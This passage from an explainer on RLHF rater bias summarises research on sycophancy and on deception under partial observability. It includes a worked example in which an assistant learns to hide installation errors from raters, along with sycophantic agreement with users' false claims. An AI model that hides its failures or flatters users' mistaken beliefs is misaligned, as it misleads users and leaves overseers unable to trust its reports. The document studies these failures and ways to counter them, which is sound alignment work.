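More recent measurements suggest that raters favour agreement only modestly, and often for good reason. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons. A language model judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time.

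| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap | Gap for false moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Some of the larger gaps occurred where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. But if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model might still learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

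A small gap isn't reassuring by itself either. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60 percent that became 94 percent in the worked example. The important measure is how large the preference is when the user is mistaken, and the three datasets differ on that.

Besides ratings, information about the user can also influence sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should not have. The rate rose by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

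### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour because they don't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a log without any message may mean that it never tried the installation or that it failed and hid the error.

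Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful installation is worth 5, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5. If the installation works half the time, an honest attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and an attempt that hides any errors is worth 0. But a rater who sees an empty log may think there is only a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure. This rater values an empty log at −0.5, so hiding errors seems to be worth 2.25 on average. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors. The honest attempt would look better only to a rater who put the chance of a hidden failure above 80 percent.

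In the model of Lang and colleagues, the rater makes Boltzmann choices based on how much reward they believe each log represents. Standard RLHF treats these beliefs as facts, so it favours the policy that looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy isn't truly the best, it differs from the best policy in at least one of two ways. It makes raters overestimate its reward more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it gives up real reward to make raters underestimate its reward less, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the truly best policy doesn't also look best.

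The argument is short. For any policy,

apparent reward − true reward = average overestimate − average underestimate

RLHF selects a policy with a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the best policy, so the difference between apparent and true reward is larger for the selected policy. Evaluators must therefore either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

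Knowing exactly what raters believe would help developers look for rewards that explain the ratings, but it might not be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that, given those beliefs, the ratings determine the total reward of each course of events, except for a constant and any changes that average out to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose a rater who sees that log considers the two cases equally likely. Adding 10 to the value of a success with messages off and subtracting 10 from a success with messages on would not change the rater's choices, but an assistant that learned these rewards would still switch the messages off.

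In other cases the ratings leave no such ambiguity, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Lang and colleagues tested four simple cases with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. This approach requires developers to know what each rater believes about the things the rater can't see, so a misconception that nobody has thought of would still affect the inferred rewards.

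### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

Developers usually combine many people's ratings and leave out of the reward model's input who gave each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from that input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were given or an irrational habit.

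Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 20 percent of users have low incomes and value information about it at 10, while the other 80 percent value it at −1. The average value is 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But a response that mentions the grant loses 80 percent of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model gives it a low score.

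Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a over b)

Scoring an option by how often it beats the others is a well-known voting rule, which ignores how much the option matters to each voter. Raters, like voters under this rule, may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. The ranking matches average value if the hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random noise to every answer, but a bias towards flattery affects some answers more than others.

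They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, if the low-income students valued the grant information at only 2, they would make the same choices, but its average value would be −0.4, so the chatbot would do better to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore let the reward model learn a range of values for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

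P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50 percent when the two means are equal. A large spread indicates that something hidden affects how people rate the answer. The researchers summarise this with r², the share of variation in value due to differences between the answers' means.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for the mixture, although nothing in the training data indicated that there were two kinds. They then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training, another version of the method with this scoring rated a harmful answer above a safe one 13 percent of the time, compared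 with 25 percent for a standard reward model. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only 2 points.

This method can detect an unexpected difference between raters, but it doesn't identify the cause. The version that avoided more harmful answers had an r² of 0.53 on the harmlessness ratings alone, so a low r² doesn't prove that a dataset mixes two goals. The method also depends on raters disagreeing. If every rater always chose the flattering answer, the reward model would score that answer highly with no sign of a problem.

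### Feedback that is wrong in unknown places

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how much feedback a machine needs when ratings are biased on some prompts. Biased prompts make up a fraction α of the total. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which answers are better on those prompts. Ratings there depart from an even split by ε, and ratings on all other prompts are coin flips. If choosing the policy for the wrong world costs γ, then after n ratings every method has, in at least one of the worlds,

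expected loss ≥ (γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε), or about 8ε² when ε is small.

Because of the exponential, the minimum loss shrinks quickly as the number of ratings grows. Suppose 5 percent of prompts are affected, ε is 0.1, and we want the expected loss to be at most 1 percent of γ. The formula then requires at least about 800 ratings. Gaikwad also considers an oracle that flags the affected prompts. A simple majority vote on the flagged prompts would then need about 230 ratings, though the machine would have to look through about 4,600 prompts to find enough flagged ones. Knowing where the feedback is biased therefore reduces the number of ratings needed, but not the number of prompts.

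The definition of bias has a problem, however, because two different worlds can produce identical ratings. In the first world, raters choose the better answer with probability ½ + ε, and in the second with probability ½ − ε. Suppose the correct answer about the brain is better in the first world and the flattering one is better in the second. With ε = 0.1, raters in the first world choose the correct answer 60 percent of the time. Raters in the second choose the flattering answer 40 percent of the time, so they also choose the correct one 60 percent of the time. No number of ratings can distinguish the two worlds, even with the oracle.

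Gaikwad's proofs assume that the ratings differ between the worlds. They would differ if raters favoured the better answer in both, but then the ratings would be noisy rather than biased. They would also differ if raters favoured the worse answer in both, but the machine would need this information to interpret the majority correctly. To correct a bias, developers therefore need to know its direction as well as where it occurs, and they can learn the direction only by judging some of the flagged answers in another way. The working paper describes planned experiments but reports no results from them.

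### Remedies and the judges they rely on

Developers can try to model the raters' errors. Horter and colleagues did this by giving less weight to comparisons that a language model classified as biased. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example of the two answers, the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing flattery is 0.41, which cancels the reward difference and leaves flattery at its original 20 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training.

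The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also corrects only the bias it was designed for. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines a different source of bias in ratings, which a penalty on agreement might not remove. Modelling rater error therefore can't detect a bias that nobody anticipated.

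Asking several raters and taking a majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If five raters each independently have a 60 percent chance of choosing the flattering answer, the majority will choose it 68 percent of the time. Voting helps only when most raters would usually choose correctly. Sharma and colleagues asked five crowdworkers without internet access to judge each pair of answers about a misconception. They usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Disagreement among raters is more useful than a majority vote for finding an unexpected bias, provided some raters don't share it, but someone still has to decide which raters are right.

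In the GPT-4o case, expert checks came closest to detecting an unanticipated problem. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good, and that it will test for sycophancy. The new tests can detect sycophancy if it returns, but catching the next unlisted bias will again depend on whether an expert notices it and whether managers listen. Experts also have biases, and may share some with the raters.

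Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI judges, which might avoid the raters' biases. But an AI judge's scoring instructions can also introduce a bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They had a language model write scoring instructions for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

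They then trained a small language model with an AI judge that followed either these instructions or instructions for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained for the opposite values. The chosen value led to more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, and the average gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this problem, and with 20 randomly chosen values the effect went in both directions. So the experiment shows that an AI judge can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice. With an AI judge, the unknown biases are those of the people who write the instructions and the model that interprets them.

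Written principles have the same weakness, because a person or a model has to apply them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but it had not tested whether the updated model followed that guideline.

Researchers can also extract principles from the ratings. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of comparisons into written principles that people can inspect for biases. This could reveal a bias that nobody had listed, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. The reader still has to decide whether a principle reflects a bias or a reasonable preference. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead uses a language model to condense the reasons people give for their choices into a few named dimensions. This makes the learned preferences easier to inspect, but raters can't mention a bias they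 don't know they have.
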